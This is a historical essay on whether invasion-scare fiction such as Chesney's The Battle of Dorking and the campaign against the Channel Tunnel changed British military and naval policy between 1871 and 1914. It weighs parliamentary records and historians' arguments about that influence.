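# Did invasion-scare literature change military and naval policy before 1914?

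## The stories, the decision-makers and how influence can be tested

Invasion-scare fiction consists of stories, plays and serials in which a foreign enemy lands on home soil in the near future. The writers usually wanted better defences, and they often let the enemy win because the nation had neglected its army or navy. It is part of future-war fiction, which covers any story about a coming war, including those in which the writer's own country attacks or wins. Such stories flourished in Britain, France and Germany between 1871 and the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Some contemporaries and historians have credited them with influencing governments. The claim is hard to settle because the stories appeared in the same years as real naval rivalries, newspaper campaigns and considerable lobbying by generals and admirals, and much of this also pushed governments to strengthen their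 defences.

The literary historian I. F. Clarke, who spent decades cataloguing the genre, estimated in *Future-War Fiction* (1997) that probably at least about four hundred stories appeared in English, French or German between 1871 and 1914. By his account, everything written earlier would have fitted into a small briefcase. In May 1871 George Chesney, a British army colonel, published *The Battle of Dorking*, in which Germany invades and subjugates Britain. After that, new stories appeared every year, and dozens came out in anxious times such as the dispute over a Channel tunnel in 1882 or the Agadir crisis of 1911, a Franco-German confrontation over Morocco. About two-thirds stayed close to the political and military facts of the day. Clarke reads most of them as arguments for a bigger army or more ships.

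Until about 1900 many of the authors were officers or public men; after that, journalists from the new mass newspapers took over. Some were very close to power. Hugh Arnold-Forster, a member of parliament whose story of a duel between ironclads went through eight pamphlet editions after 1888, later held office at the Admiralty, which makes it hard to treat his writing as an outside influence on the government.

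### Who decided on defence

The Cabinet decided British defence policy, largely through the budget. The War Office, under the Secretary of State for War, ran the army, and the Admiralty, under the First Lord, ran the navy. Each winter the two departments drew up their plans for the coming year, the Treasury tried to trim them, and the Cabinet settled any disputes that the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the service ministers could not resolve. The government then put the army and navy budgets, known as the estimates, to the House of Commons. MPs could cut or refuse a sum, but the Commons' own rules prevented them from increasing one, since only ministers could propose spending. An MP frightened by a novel could therefore ask questions, make speeches and embarrass the government, but he could not increase the navy's budget to pay for more ships.

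Two quarrels over spending show who held power. In 1862 Liberal MPs backed William Gladstone, then Chancellor, against his own Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, who had to accept lower spending. Lord Welby, once the Treasury's senior official, recalls this in his preface to *The Political Writings of Richard Cobden* (1903). In 1894, when Gladstone was Prime Minister, his First Lord of the Admiralty asked for an enormous naval increase. Gladstone refused, and resigned after he found himself in a minority of two in the Cabinet. "We got the ships and Mr. Gladstone went," said Admiral John Fisher, then one of the naval lords, quoted by the historian Keeling (2018) in *British Liberal Internationalism in Retreat*.

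So an author had to reach, directly or through others, some fifteen or twenty ministers and the officers who briefed them. Keeling argues that in the 1880s those officers also lobbied, worked on friendly newspapers, and used their standing as experts to take over decisions that politicians had once kept for themselves.

From 1902, ministers and service chiefs also met in the Committee of Imperial Defence to examine defence questions, including invasion. The committee could only advise, but its papers are useful to historians because they record arguments about invasion in some detail, whereas the Cabinet kept no minutes before 1916. For the genre's first thirty years, before the committee existed, the evidence is scattered through letters, diaries and departmental memoranda.

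### Three panics before the fiction

Scares were older than the stories. A scare is a short period of intense public alarm about defence, in the press and in parliament. Contemporaries also called it a "panic". In *The Three Panics* (1862), the free-trade politician Richard Cobden dated the alarms to 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61. France was the supposed invader each time, and Cobden had negotiated a commercial treaty with France before writing the work.

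Steam power lay behind all of these alarms. A sailing fleet had to wait for the wind, but steamers could in theory carry an army across the Channel in hours. Palmerston told the Commons in 1845 that the Channel had become "nothing more than a river passable by a steam bridge". The next year Sir John Burgoyne, the army's Inspector-General of Fortifications, questioned in a memorandum whether the navy could prevent a landing and complained that the country had no fortresses. The Duke of Wellington, then Commander-in-Chief, supported him in a private letter, which appeared in print in January 1848. Wellington thought the French could land 40,000 men in any weather and seize London. According to Keeling, this first alarm lasted only a few months.

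In December 1851 Louis Napoleon, nephew of Napoleon I, took power in a coup, and the fear of invasion came back. It died away in 1853, and by 1854 Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War.

The last of the three was the most severe. In January 1858 Italian nationalists tried to kill Louis Napoleon, now the Emperor Napoleon III, with a bomb made in Birmingham. Britain and France were already at odds over Italy, and the French had launched *Gloire*, the first seagoing ironclad. Men across Britain joined the Rifle Volunteers, a new part-time home-defence movement. Palmerston's government spent millions ringing Portsmouth and Plymouth with forts. Defence spending rose by almost a third between 1859 and 1861.

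Cobden thought all of this groundless. He compared the two fleets year by year and argued that Britain had long kept a lead of about three to two. France, in his view, lived by trade and would ruin itself by an unprovoked attack. He observed that people in a panic forget what the country has already spent on its safety, and he hinted that the army and navy stood to gain from the alarm.

The Spectator's review, *The Three Panics*, published on 26 April 1862, accepted most of Cobden's facts but denied that they settled anything. The reviewer argued that what the French ruler could do, whatever he intended, had alarmed thinking people in 1859. The reviewer also rejected Cobden's claim that the executive had deceived the public, since the public itself had raised Palmerston to power, insisted on a new navy and filled the Volunteers' ranks. Cobden did overstate his case on the military facts.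 Keeling, who is otherwise sympathetic to him, accepts that the French fleet of the 1850s posed a real, though exaggerated, challenge to the Royal Navy. It is harder to say whether the government led the public or followed it, and the same disagreement recurs with nearly every later scare.

The dates matter most in judging fiction's influence. Britain began a large fort-building programme, raised a volunteer army and sharply increased spending a decade or more before *The Battle of Dorking* appeared. Keeling cites the historian Michael Partridge's count of well over a hundred works on Britain's vulnerability between 1845 and 1870, many by retired or half-pay officers. These were treatises and tracts, so public alarm evidently did not depend on fiction. Clarke holds that after 1871 fiction replaced the pamphlet "almost overnight" as the most efficient way of airing such matters. If he is right,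 fiction's influence has to be judged against that of the pamphlet, which had been fairly effective.

The panics also influenced men who would later hold office. Joseph Chamberlain and Charles Dilke, both future Liberal ministers, joined the Volunteers. Lord Salisbury, then a journalist and later a Conservative Prime Minister, took the French threat seriously. Gladstone never forgot that as Chancellor he had failed to stop the forts. These men had firm opinions about invasion long before Chesney published his story.

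The word "panic" always implied a judgement. Hirst (1913), in *The Six Panics, and Other Essays*, extended Cobden's list of panics to include the naval alarm of 1884, the dreadnought panic of 1909 and a scare about foreign airships over English towns. He said that a successful panic always ended in an "abominable waste of public money", and he wanted to shame statesmen out of it. The Spectator (1913) replied that it was an abuse of words to call the precautions of the 1850s a panic, given the new French emperor's name and early thirst for military renown.

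### Ships or soldiers

Palmerston's forts provoked a reaction among naval men, who later remembered those years as a time when the country had forgotten its fleet. In the later 1860s they laid the foundations of what became the blue-water school. It argued that an invader needs transports, which are helpless against warships, so no large army could cross the Channel while the Royal Navy commanded it. If the navy lost command, an enemy could starve Britain by stopping its imports, without invading. The school concluded that money should go to the fleet first, and that the army at home need only be strong enough to deal with raids.

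Their opponents feared a "bolt from the blue", a surprise attack without a declaration of war. It might come when the fleet was away or unready, and a few days' control of the Channel might be enough for an invasion. If so, Britain needed a large army at home. Cobden had already argued that alarmists needed surprise, because once they admitted that a quarrel must come first, "you have time to collect your fleet, and drill an army".

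In 1883 the War Office published an answer to that objection. Colonel J. F. Maurice of its Intelligence Branch had gone through the wars of 1700 to 1870 and counted 107 cases in which fighting began without a formal declaration, against fewer than ten in which a declaration came first. The London *Standard* pointed out that many of his examples fell in periods of general war or obvious tension, when nobody could have been taken unawares. Even so, Keeling reports that in 1905 Sir George Clarke, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, was still complaining that senior army officers kept citing Maurice in support of a larger army. Clarke, a supporter of the blue-water school, had himself published a future-war story, *The Last Great Naval War*, under a pseudonym in 1891.

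The quarrel shaped the fiction, because a writer who wanted to land an army in Kent or Essex first had to get rid of the Royal Navy. Chesney destroys it early in his tale. This helped the plot, but it also took a side in a budget dispute, since readers who believed it had reason to want more soldiers. A tale of undergunned cruisers, if believed, was a reason to want more ships instead. A rise in defence spending after a popular story therefore proves little unless we know which service got the money.

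### Testing a claim of influence

Anyone who says that a particular story changed policy ought to be able to answer five questions.

1. Did the text appear before the decision? The date that matters is the one on which ministers made up their minds, which may fall months before parliament heard of it.
2. Do the deciders' own papers mention it? A minister's letter or a committee memorandum is worth far more than the memoirs of an author with books to sell. Silence counts against the claim, but not decisively: the record is thin, and a minister might not care to admit that a magazine story had moved him.
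3. Did the government adopt what the author actually proposed? If he asked for conscription and the Cabinet built battleships, he had at best helped a general mood along.
4. Would some other cause have been enough without the story?
5. Did equally popular texts fail? If one bestseller preceded a reform and three others preceded nothing, popularity does not explain the reform.

Most claims that a story changed policy are hard to sustain because something else could have caused the change. In March 1862 two ironclads, the *Monitor* and the *Merrimac*, fought in the American Civil War. By late April, according to The Spectator, the House of Commons had insisted on suspending work on the forts and hurrying on the ironclad fleet. If a gripping novel about ironclads had come out that month, people would probably have credited it with the change in policy.

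"Influence" can also mean several things. A text may win attention, which shows in sales, reviews and parodies. It may put a subject on the agenda, so that ministers have to answer questions or set up an inquiry. It may change a decision. It may also change spending, which does not always follow from a decision, since governments announce programmes and then trim them. Each of these is harder to achieve than the one before, and evidence of one is not evidence of the next. Wellington's letter caused a sensation in 1848, but the alarm was over within months. The scare of 1859 raised spending, but by 1862 MPs were forcing the totals down again.

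### Where historians stand

Clarke gives the genre the most credit. He writes of the "undisputed effectiveness" of Chesney's story and describes senior officers who took up fiction because they had seen it work. His evidence is strongest on readers and imitators. It shows that officers believed a story was the best way to persuade taxpayers to fund more troops and ships, but not that they succeeded. Cecil Eby, in *The Road to Armageddon* (1987), and A. J. A. Morris, in *The Scaremongers* (1984), also credit the stories with real influence, Morris as part of a wider press campaign for rearmament.

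John Gooch, in *The Prospect of War* (1981), is more doubtful. He regarded the alarm about the navy in the 1880s as "well-justified", and if the fleet really was weak, that largely explains why governments built ships. Keeling, drawing on newer naval research, thinks the weakness was a myth and the Royal Navy was easily the strongest fleet in the world. On that view, persuasion matters more, because the danger was too small to explain why ministers spent so much. But in his account, serving officers and their allies in the press and parliament did most of the persuading, and novelists played only a small part.

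A. Michael Matin has studied the military men who wrote invasion stories and takes their purposes seriously, but even he concedes that the effects on attitudes and policy "must remain largely in the realm of speculation". Melby (2019) highlights this concession in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, and doubts that the stories' popularity is good evidence of fear. He argues that readers could enjoy them as spectacles in which they were invited to take part. The variety of enemies supports him to some degree. In the stories of 1896 alone, Britain fought the United States, then the United States and France together, then Russia and Turkey with Austria as an ally, then France and Germany with American help. No war office could have planned for all of these wars, and it is hard to believe that the public dreaded them all at once.

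In the *Introduction* to his book *Invasions* (2025), Melby ties the genre's growth to ideas about public opinion and the public's influence on military planning. If he is right, an invasion story could affect a politician who had not read it or did not believe it, as long as he thought voters had read and believed it.

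## The Battle of Dorking and British army reform, 1871–1872

In Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871, reissued in 1914), an old man tells his grandchildren, who are about to emigrate, how Britain was invaded fifty years earlier, when he was a government clerk and a part-time soldier in the Volunteers. A rising in India has drawn away part of the regular army, ten thousand men have gone to defend Canada against the United States, and nearly half of the troops still at home are in Ireland. A decoy has drawn the best part of the fleet to the Dardanelles, and other ships are in the West Indies and the China seas. When a power that is plainly Germany annexes Holland and Denmark, the press clamours for war and the government declares it. The enemy is fully prepared, but the Admiralty has to scrape together a fleet to send into the North Sea, where torpedoes destroy all but one of the ironclads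 almost at once. The Germans land in Sussex, break the British line on the hills at Dorking, south of London, and go on to the capital. Britain loses its empire and has to pay tribute.

Chesney was an engineer officer who had been through the Indian rebellion of 1857, and in 1871 he had just become head of a new college training engineers for India. The campaign in his story goes wrong in ways that an officer with his experience would notice. The narrator's regiment swells to 1,400 men and has too few rifles. The Tower of London issues old smooth-bore muskets, but the country has no ammunition for them. The brigadier first meets his men on the morning they march. Food arrives as flour and raw joints, which nobody has the time or the means to cook. Then a rumour spreads that the enemy has taken Woolwich, the only arsenal, and the men understand that the country is lost if this is true.

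Chesney asked for a better organised army and said that higher spending was unnecessary, so a rise in spending would not be something he had argued for. *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain* (Kirkwood, 2012) reads the story as a plea for more money, but its narrator remarks that the army "cost enough, and more than enough" for a proper defence. In an anonymous letter to The Spectator, reprinted that August in a New Zealand newspaper now held in the digital archive Papers Past, Chesney called himself a Liberal and said that larger establishments were not wanted. He asked instead for organisation: a less centralised War Office, reserves that could take the field, protection for London, and a second arsenal in the middle of the country. The plot does imply that more regulars should be kept at home, since much of the trouble starts with their absence, but it does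 not follow that he wanted a bigger army in total.

The story came out in the May number of *Blackwood's Magazine* and sold extremely well. By 3 May, one reader in the Open University's records was urging that it be printed as a pamphlet and sent everywhere. Kirkwood counts seven reprints of the magazine issue. A sixpenny pamphlet then sold over 80,000 copies in June and another 30,000 in July. Translations into six languages had appeared by the end of the year. An online list, *Reactions to The Battle of Dorking*, has fourteen replies, sequels and parodies from 1871, including a version from the German side and *Mrs Brown on the Battle of Dorking*.

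### Gladstone and parliament

In September 1871 Gladstone, the Prime Minister, attacked the story in a speech to the Working Men's Liberal Association at Whitby. He said he would not have minded it if the British could have kept it to themselves, but such things go abroad and "make us ridiculous in the eyes of the whole world". He allowed that the writers might be sincere, but said the practical result was "the spending of more and more of your money", and he told his audience to be on their guard against alarmism. The Spectator reported that at Greenwich that autumn he said he felt little more charity towards spreading panics than towards spreading smallpox or cattle plague.

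Prime ministers rarely discuss magazine fiction in public speeches, so Gladstone's Whitby speech is good evidence that the story had the government's attention. Kirkwood goes further, arguing that it shows Liberals in both Houses treated the story as a real threat to their policy. The speech is weaker evidence that the story affected spending. Gladstone's own government had raised the army estimates steeply some months before the story appeared, and it must have been convenient to blame alarmists for the expense. He also had old grievances about defence spending, having failed to stop Palmerston's forts. Still, decision-makers rarely said in public, as he did, that stories like this one cost the taxpayer money.

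MPs and peers began using the title at once, in remarks that Kirkwood has collected. In June 1871 Lord Dunsany said he would not be surprised to hear of a Battle of Dorking any day. In August the Marquess of Hertford, who had returned from watching Prussian army exercises, listed the defeats that had driven Prussia, Austria and France towards compulsory service. He prayed that England would not need a Battle of Dorking to bring it to its senses. Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer, was still citing the story in 1877, in a debate about torpedoes.

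These speeches show that the story was well known, but none of them connects it with a vote or decision. Hertford used it to argue for conscription, which the government had already rejected. Sir William Edmonstone, a retired naval officer, used the title in 1875 as a name for the kind of discussion he disliked, and by 1888 the Irish nationalist Timothy Healy was using it to mock his opponents in a debate on land purchase.

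Philip Muntz, a Liberal MP, made the most useful of the remarks. In March 1872 he said that there had been a panic in the public and the press the year before, and he repeated an official's view that publications like Chesney's had stimulated it. They may well have done, but the panic had begun more than a month before Chesney's story was published. On 23 March 1871, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, an MP who wanted to hold the army estimates down complained that the country had "lately been subjected to a panic". He thought it had made few converts outside Pall Mall, the London street of the War Office and the service clubs.

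### The manoeuvres of September 1871

Kirkwood's boldest claim is that the "genesis" of the army's manoeuvres that autumn lay in Chesney's story. On 16 September the Duke of Cambridge, the army's commander-in-chief, watched from near the Hog's Back, a Surrey ridge west of Dorking, as more than 18,000 men attacked a defending force of just under 10,000. With reserves and auxiliaries, the army had brought out nearly 33,000 men. Chesney's story, published four months earlier, had set its battle on the same range of hills.

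*The Battle of Dorking* cannot have prompted the autumn camp of 1871, because the camp had already been proposed before the story went on sale in the May number of *Blackwood's*. According to Hansard, Edward Cardwell, the Secretary of State for War, answered a question in the Commons on 3 March about the "proposed camps of instruction", saying that the estimates already contained £10,000 for Volunteers who attended such camps. On 30 March he spoke of "the large camp of instruction, proposed to be held in the autumn". A question recorded in Hansard shows that by 18 April the commanders of Volunteer corps had heard that it would be in Hampshire in September.

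Later exchanges fit the same chronology. On 25 May, Cardwell read out a resolution from a meeting of landowners and farmers in Berkshire, by then the favoured site, who had agreed to help the troops (Hansard). On 31 July, the county's MP, Colonel Loyd Lindsay, said that preparations had been going on throughout the previous four months. In the same debate, Cardwell said that he had originated the idea himself (Hansard).

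The story did not determine the location either. Cardwell gave up the Berkshire plan at the end of July because the harvest was late and farmers could not spare their horses for transport. He moved the exercise to open country around Aldershot, the army's main camp. He had already chosen Aldershot as the base because, he said, this was the first year of such manoeuvres (Hansard, 13 July). Loyd Lindsay did not believe the harvest explanation. He thought the supply department had collapsed, and asked what use there was in spending £15 million a year on an army that could not march thirty miles. His complaint resembled Chesney's, but he took his examples from the Crimea, where British soldiers had starved within seven miles of their base, and from the French defeat of 1870, and nobody in the debate mentioned Dorking.

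The story may have affected how newspapers wrote about the manoeuvres or how spectators saw them, but that would be a much smaller effect than the one Kirkwood claims.

### Men, money and Volunteers

Cardwell's reforms came before *The Battle of Dorking*. France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, and Parliament voted 20,000 extra men for the army before the session ended. By 16 February 1871, the army had made a net gain of 18,351 men. That evening Cardwell presented estimates of £15,851,700, which Hansard records as £2,886,700 more than the year before, or about £1.5 million more if the earlier total includes the emergency money voted in 1870.

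Cardwell also set out most of his programme. He proposed to abolish purchase, the system by which officers bought their commissions and promotions. The Crown would appoint Militia and Volunteer officers, taking over from the Lords Lieutenant, its representatives in the counties. Regiments would recruit in their own districts, and Volunteers would train alongside regulars more often. A further clause would let the state take over the railways in an emergency. Kirkwood counts railway planning among the later developments that recall Chesney's story. Cardwell attributed his proposals to the war in Europe, which he told the Commons had no parallel in recorded history and had given the public an interest in the army that "in former years, it has been very difficult to evoke".

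If anything, Cardwell's army reform bill influenced Chesney's story. The narrator of *The Battle of Dorking* is commenting on the bill then before parliament when he recalls that the government brought forward a scheme of army reform after the French defeat, "a half-and-half affair at best", and let it fall through. The story might have helped the bill after May, but Chesney told *The Spectator* that the bill did not go very far, though he gave the government credit for being the first to try.

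Army spending fell after the story appeared in 1871, when it should have risen if the story had any effect. Two years later The Spectator put the army estimates at about £14.5 million, some £1.3 million below those of 1871. Much of that fall was expected, since Cardwell had said that about £1 million of the 1871 total would not recur. The number of Volunteers also fell, from the 170,671 Cardwell had counted in February 1871 to about 160,000. Gooch calls Volunteer recruiting between 1868 and 1872 disastrous. This counts against the view that the story moved the public, because its narrator is a Volunteer and frightened readers could have joined without waiting for a minister to act. Men had joined in large numbers during the scare of 1859, without a bestseller to prompt them. Cardwell's plan to strike inefficient corps off the grant list may account for part of the decline.

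Matin, too, finds little discernible effect on military spending. Even Chesney's admirers did not claim one. In 1900 the military writer Spenser Wilkinson, introducing a reprint of one of Chesney's articles, said that the story "would surely have brought about the reform it was written to promote" if prosperity had not numbed the country.

Chesney probably did more for army reform through his treatise *Indian Polity* and his official work than through *The Battle of Dorking*. The treatise, published in 1868, recommended merging the separate armies of British India, among other changes. Kirkwood reports that the authorities adopted many of its proposals over the following decades. Chesney helped run the Indian army during that period, as secretary of the military department in Calcutta from 1880 and later as the military member of the Viceroy's council, so it is hard to separate the book's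 influence from his own.

### The arsenal and the London forts

The second arsenal was Chesney's most specific request and should be the easiest to trace. In 1875 Edmonstone was still defending the use of Woolwich as the single central depot. The army eventually opened two more depots to take some of the pressure off Woolwich, but both were in London, at the Nine Elms and Bishopsgate railway stations. Chesney had wanted a reserve in a central position, and in the story he suggests Birmingham, so that losing the capital would not also mean losing the country's arms.

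The forts are a more plausible example of the story's influence. By 1903 the government had completed thirteen along the North Downs, known as the London Defence Positions. Three overlook Chesney's fictional battlefield, and two more guard the ground where the Duke of Cambridge had watched the manoeuvres. Kirkwood says that one "cannot draw a direct line of causation" from a story to forts finished decades later. He still finds the match in location striking, and thinks the cross-party support for the forts shows a great change in attitudes to defence, especially among Liberals.

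Unlike the manoeuvres, the forts came after the story, and they address its author's complaint that London lay open to a sudden attack. But geography explains well enough why the forts and the fictional battle share a location. The North Downs are the last high ground between the south coast and London, so an engineer choosing a place for an imaginary army to stand in 1871 would look at the same ridge and railway junctions as the men who planned real defences twenty years later. Kirkwood's survey of parliament also shows that references to the story fell away during the 1870s and revived only in the late 1880s, by which time there were new reasons for alarm. The memory of Dorking may have made the forts easier to defend in the Commons, but showing this would take a War Office paper or a minister's letter, and Kirkwood cites neither.

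### Possible or probable?

*The Times* had objected that nobody was likely to destroy the British fleet. Chesney replied in a letter to *The Spectator* that "the question is surely not one of probability, but of possibility". If invasion was impossible in all circumstances, he argued, the Volunteers were pointless, since nobody meant to send them abroad. If it was possible, he thought it madness to refuse to pay a trifling insurance on the nation's wealth.

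William Harcourt, a barrister and Liberal MP who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, took the other side. In a letter to *The Times* on 16 January 1872 he argued, much as Cobden had, that invasion panics recurred in cycles, and declared an invasion by any power or combination of powers "impossible". Army officers wrote in to contradict him, most of them anonymously. One, signing as "J.S.L.", pointed out that in 1805 the French admiral Villeneuve had drawn Nelson's fleet across the Atlantic, and claimed that this left the Channel to the French for nearly three weeks. He left out the British squadrons that stayed off Brest and in the Downs. Another asked what qualified Harcourt to judge, when Napoleon and Wellington had both thought an invasion possible. Harcourt answered that he was more afraid of being run over by a hansom cab than of being killed by a German.

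The joke is good, but it weakens Harcourt's original claim. People do get killed by cabs, so by comparing the two risks he was treating invasion as unlikely rather than impossible. He had started by claiming that it was impossible, which was more than he needed to claim or could prove, and his critics had only to find one way it might happen.

On 15 May he took his case to the Royal United Service Institution, the London society where officers debated their profession. His main argument there was better than any in his letters. He argued that if the whole fleet were gone, as Chesney supposes, an enemy could bring over as many men as it liked and keep reinforcing them, and no army Britain could afford would be enough. He also accused *The Battle of Dorking* of begging the question, because it assumes a naval disaster that Chesney should have shown to be likely.

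Harcourt also said that it had taken 400 transports to carry the British army to the Crimea in 1854 and 280 to carry the French. A captain in the Royal Engineers wrote to *The Times* with the official return, which gave less than a quarter of his number. The correction mattered because the difficulty of collecting and protecting so much shipping was a large part of the practical case against invasion. *The Times*, which had supported Harcourt until then, rebuked him for dismissing the need for a second line of defence. Harcourt challenged Colonel Charles Chesney, George's elder brother and one of the best-known military critics of the day, to produce "not a popular but a scientific" account of the Dorking campaign.

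Charles Chesney turned the charge of begging the question back on Harcourt. He wrote on 27 May that Harcourt's theory required a fleet that was manned, all together and always in the right place, with a complete army waiting on the spot in case an invader slipped past. By 5 June Harcourt was using Charles Chesney's troop figures. He described himself as a barrister who had drawn out the experts by cross-examination, and then dropped the subject. When the Institution met again that month, he used his privileges as lecturer to keep the *Times* letters out of the discussion. Kirkwood, who relies partly on Matin's account of these meetings, judges that Harcourt had clearly lost.

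On the shipping he had. The larger disagreement is harder to score, because each side was right about something different.

George Chesney's argument is effective against the claim that invasion is impossible, and he made a fair point that the government was paying for a home-defence force, the Volunteers, without making it fit to fight. But the mere possibility of invasion doesn't determine how much a government should spend, as his own comparison with insurance shows. Let *p* be the chance of an invasion, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of that loss which some precaution would prevent. The precaution is worth buying if it costs less than *p* × *L* × *r*. Chesney showed at most that *p* is greater than zero, and his story made the loss vivid. He gave no estimate of *p*, and if *p* can be anything above zero, a large enough *L* can be used to justify almost any expense.

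Chesney's requests were modest. A reserve arsenal and better drill would be worth having even if the danger were slight. Hertford's conscription would need a much greater danger to justify it, and the story offers no way to judge how great the danger was. The invasion in it depends on a rising in India, a quarrel with America, trouble in Ireland, a fleet that has been drawn away, and an enemy with a decisive new weapon. Each is believable on its own, but all of them together are far less likely than any one. Chesney could have answered, correctly, that they are not independent, since an enemy would naturally attack when British forces were busy elsewhere. That makes the combination more likely, but nobody tried to work out by how much.

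Harcourt's argument is strong against the idea that an army could replace the fleet. If the navy is gone for good, *r* is close to zero for any army Britain was likely to raise. But he treated the fleet as either safe or destroyed, and the more serious officers worried about the cases in between. The fleet might be absent or crippled for a few weeks, long enough for one expedition to cross, and then return and cut off the invader's supplies. Trained reserves that could hold out until then, or an arsenal the enemy had not captured, might save the country.

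That was the best argument for what Chesney wanted, but he does not make it in his story. Only one ironclad survives from the fleet that went out to fight, and Britain has no prospect of regaining control of the Channel in time. In that situation, Harcourt was probably right, and well-drilled Volunteers would only have delayed defeat.

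## The Channel Tunnel decision, 1882–1883

Chesney got very little of what he asked for in *The Battle of Dorking*, but the writers who attacked the Channel tunnel eleven years later got what they wanted. The government stopped the railway tunnel to France after engineers had begun boring it, and the House of Commons then voted five times against letting the work go on. A senior general had made the same argument before these writers did, which weakens what otherwise looks like a promising case of fiction changing policy.

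### The scheme

British governments had been friendly to the idea for years. Promoters registered a Channel Tunnel Company in 1872, Parliament gave it powers to acquire land in Kent in 1875, and an Anglo-French commission drafted a treaty in 1876. In February 1882 Hugh Childers, Gladstone's Secretary of State for War, reminded MPs of this history and, according to Hansard, quoted the previous government as having "no doubt of the utility of this work". That government had kept only the right to fortify the English end and to stop the traffic if war threatened. The company achieved little because investors held back.

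Sir Edward Watkin then took up the project. He was a Liberal MP and chairman of the South Eastern Railway who had worked with Cobden as a young man, and he promoted the tunnel as a way to peace through trade. As Keeling (2024) recounts in *Liberal Visions and Boring Machines*, he had a compressed-air cutter, designed by two army engineers, that could bore a seven-foot tunnel through the chalk at a yard an hour. It started near Dover in October 1880, dug 842 yards of test tunnel, and moved the next September to a site under Shakespeare Cliff. A French company began boring from Sangatte, near Calais. By March 1883, when the French stopped work, the two companies had dug well over 3,000 yards in total without serious difficulty.

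In June 1881 Watkin announced that he could finish a trial tunnel within five years. He needed an Act of Parliament to go beyond the foreshore. Both his company and the older one had bills before the Commons, and ministers had to decide whether to support the bills.

### Wolseley's objection

*The Times* raised the alarm in an editorial on 18 June 1881, two days after Watkin's announcement, and most other newspapers ignored or mocked it. The *Pall Mall Gazette* called it the "exaggeration of a panicmonger". But Keeling found that officials at the Board of Trade, the department responsible, cited the editorial when they proposed a committee of inquiry with the War Office and the Admiralty. They gave "public susceptibility" as one of their reasons, though there was very little of it at the time.

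The committee asked Sir Garnet Wolseley, the army's Quartermaster-General, for his opinion, and he sent a long memorandum in December. Wolseley accepted that fifty men could hold the tunnel mouth against 100,000 if they knew the enemy was coming, but he feared a surprise in "profound peace". A small party might cross the Channel by night and seize the English entrance, or a battalion or two might come through by train before anyone noticed. Once the French held both ends, they could bring in men and supplies without the navy being able to stop them. Even if the French never came, he thought, fear of invasion would drive Britain to conscription.

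Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, wrote privately on 24 December that he thought the military objection "absurd" and did not expect it to stop the tunnel.

Wolseley then went public. At the start of February 1882 Lord Dunsany, a peer who had long been gloomy about the country's defences, published large parts of the memorandum in a monthly review, *The Nineteenth Century*. The Duke of Cambridge, the commander-in-chief, had arranged this with Childers. Wolseley gave an interview to a news agency, and on 8 February the Duke attacked the tunnel at a hospital dinner. Two days later Childers confirmed to the Commons that Wolseley had objected and that another general, Sir John Adye, had taken the opposite view.

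When the Cabinet discussed the tunnel on 11 February, Gladstone listed eight ministers against it, three of them with question marks, and two who had said nothing. The four in favour were Gladstone himself, John Bright, and the heads of the War Office and the Admiralty. Harcourt, who had called invasion impossible in 1872, was among the eight. He was not necessarily contradicting himself, since his earlier argument had relied on the fleet, which a tunnel would bypass.

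### The committees and the votes

On 22 February Childers set up a second committee, of military and scientific experts, to work out how the tunnel could be defended. It reported in May that both companies had put their entrances in the wrong place, and that the tunnel should come up beside a first-class fortress. It also proposed a portcullis, suffocating gas, channels for pouring in shingle, sluices to flood the tunnel, and mines under the seabed. The Spectator's *The Scientific Report on the Channel Tunnel* (October 1882) judged these precautions together to be worth "just nothing at all", because a fault in one electrical wire might disable them when they were needed. The committee had conceded that it could not rule out human error.

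The Duke of Cambridge estimated that the fortress would cost at least as much as each of France's new ones, about three million pounds, and would need a garrison on the scale of Metz, which had 10,793 men in peacetime. He wanted all the money for the works paid to the Treasury before digging began. Keeling suspects that he and Wolseley were asking for defences so expensive that no politician would agree to them.

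Watkin kept tunnelling until Chamberlain took him to the High Court, and his company yielded in August. By then the Cabinet had rejected Childers's proposal to let the tunnel go ahead with the defences his committee wanted. It decided instead to refer the question to a joint select committee of both Houses. This was an odd way to settle a foreign policy question, and Gladstone more or less admitted in 1888 that ministers had done it because they could not agree.

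The joint committee, under the Liberal peer Lord Lansdowne, heard forty witnesses in 1883. Wolseley told it how his troops had seized the Suez Canal the previous August without a declaration of war. He had also commissioned Colonel Maurice's count of undeclared wars to support his case. On 10 July the committee voted six to four against the tunnel. Lansdowne and three other Liberals supported it, but two Liberals joined all four Conservatives in opposing it. The two Liberal opponents worried mainly about conscription and the cost of forts and garrisons. Chamberlain withdrew both bills on 24 July.

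Watkin tried five more times.

| Year | For | Against | Liberals for | Liberals against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 84 | 222 | 54 | 119 |
| 1885 | 98 | 281 | 59 | 133 |
| 1887 | 107 | 153 | 39 | 13 |
| 1888 | 165 | 307 | 89 | 33 |
| 1890 | 152 | 234 | 97 | 29 |

After 1886 most of the Liberals who voted supported the tunnel bill, and Gladstone spoke for it in 1888 and 1890. Conservative votes defeated it. In 1888 Conservatives voted 232 to 9 against the tunnel.

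### How popular was the opposition?

Older accounts describe a nation united against the tunnel. Clarke, the cataloguer of future-war fiction, called the opposition "a popular and national movement that affected every level of society". Whiteside (1962), in *The Tunnel Under the Channel*, wrote that a mob broke the windows of the tunnel company's offices. Keeling found no evidence from the time that this had happened, or that the company had offices of its own.

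He traces much of the older account to James Knowles, who edited *The Nineteenth Century*. In the spring of 1882 Knowles gathered over a thousand signatures against the tunnel, including those of Tennyson, two cardinals and 173 army officers. A year later he republished them in a pamphlet called *The Channel Tunnel and Public Opinion*, which Clarke took as his main evidence. Many of the signatories had written for the magazine or knew Knowles personally.

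Knowles also wrote to the trade unions but failed to win their support. The London Trades Council passed a resolution calling the opposition "absurd", and its secretary, George Shipton, helped to organise pro-tunnel meetings in five other cities. In July 1882 union leaders claiming to speak for half a million workers declared for the tunnel. Keeling found only one workers' meeting against it, held by shipping workers in the Port of London, who feared losing trade. Shipton gave evidence to Lansdowne's committee, but none of its members' seven reports mentioned his evidence.

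This evidence does not show that most people wanted a tunnel. Keeling allows that union leaders may not have spoken for their members, and he thinks most Britons who considered the question eventually opposed the tunnel. He found seventeen debates on it in local debating societies in 1882 and 1883. The tunnel's supporters lost twelve, some by a handful of votes. Chambers of commerce were divided too. Opinion was well short of unanimous, but rejecting the tunnel did not mean forcing a policy on an unwilling country.

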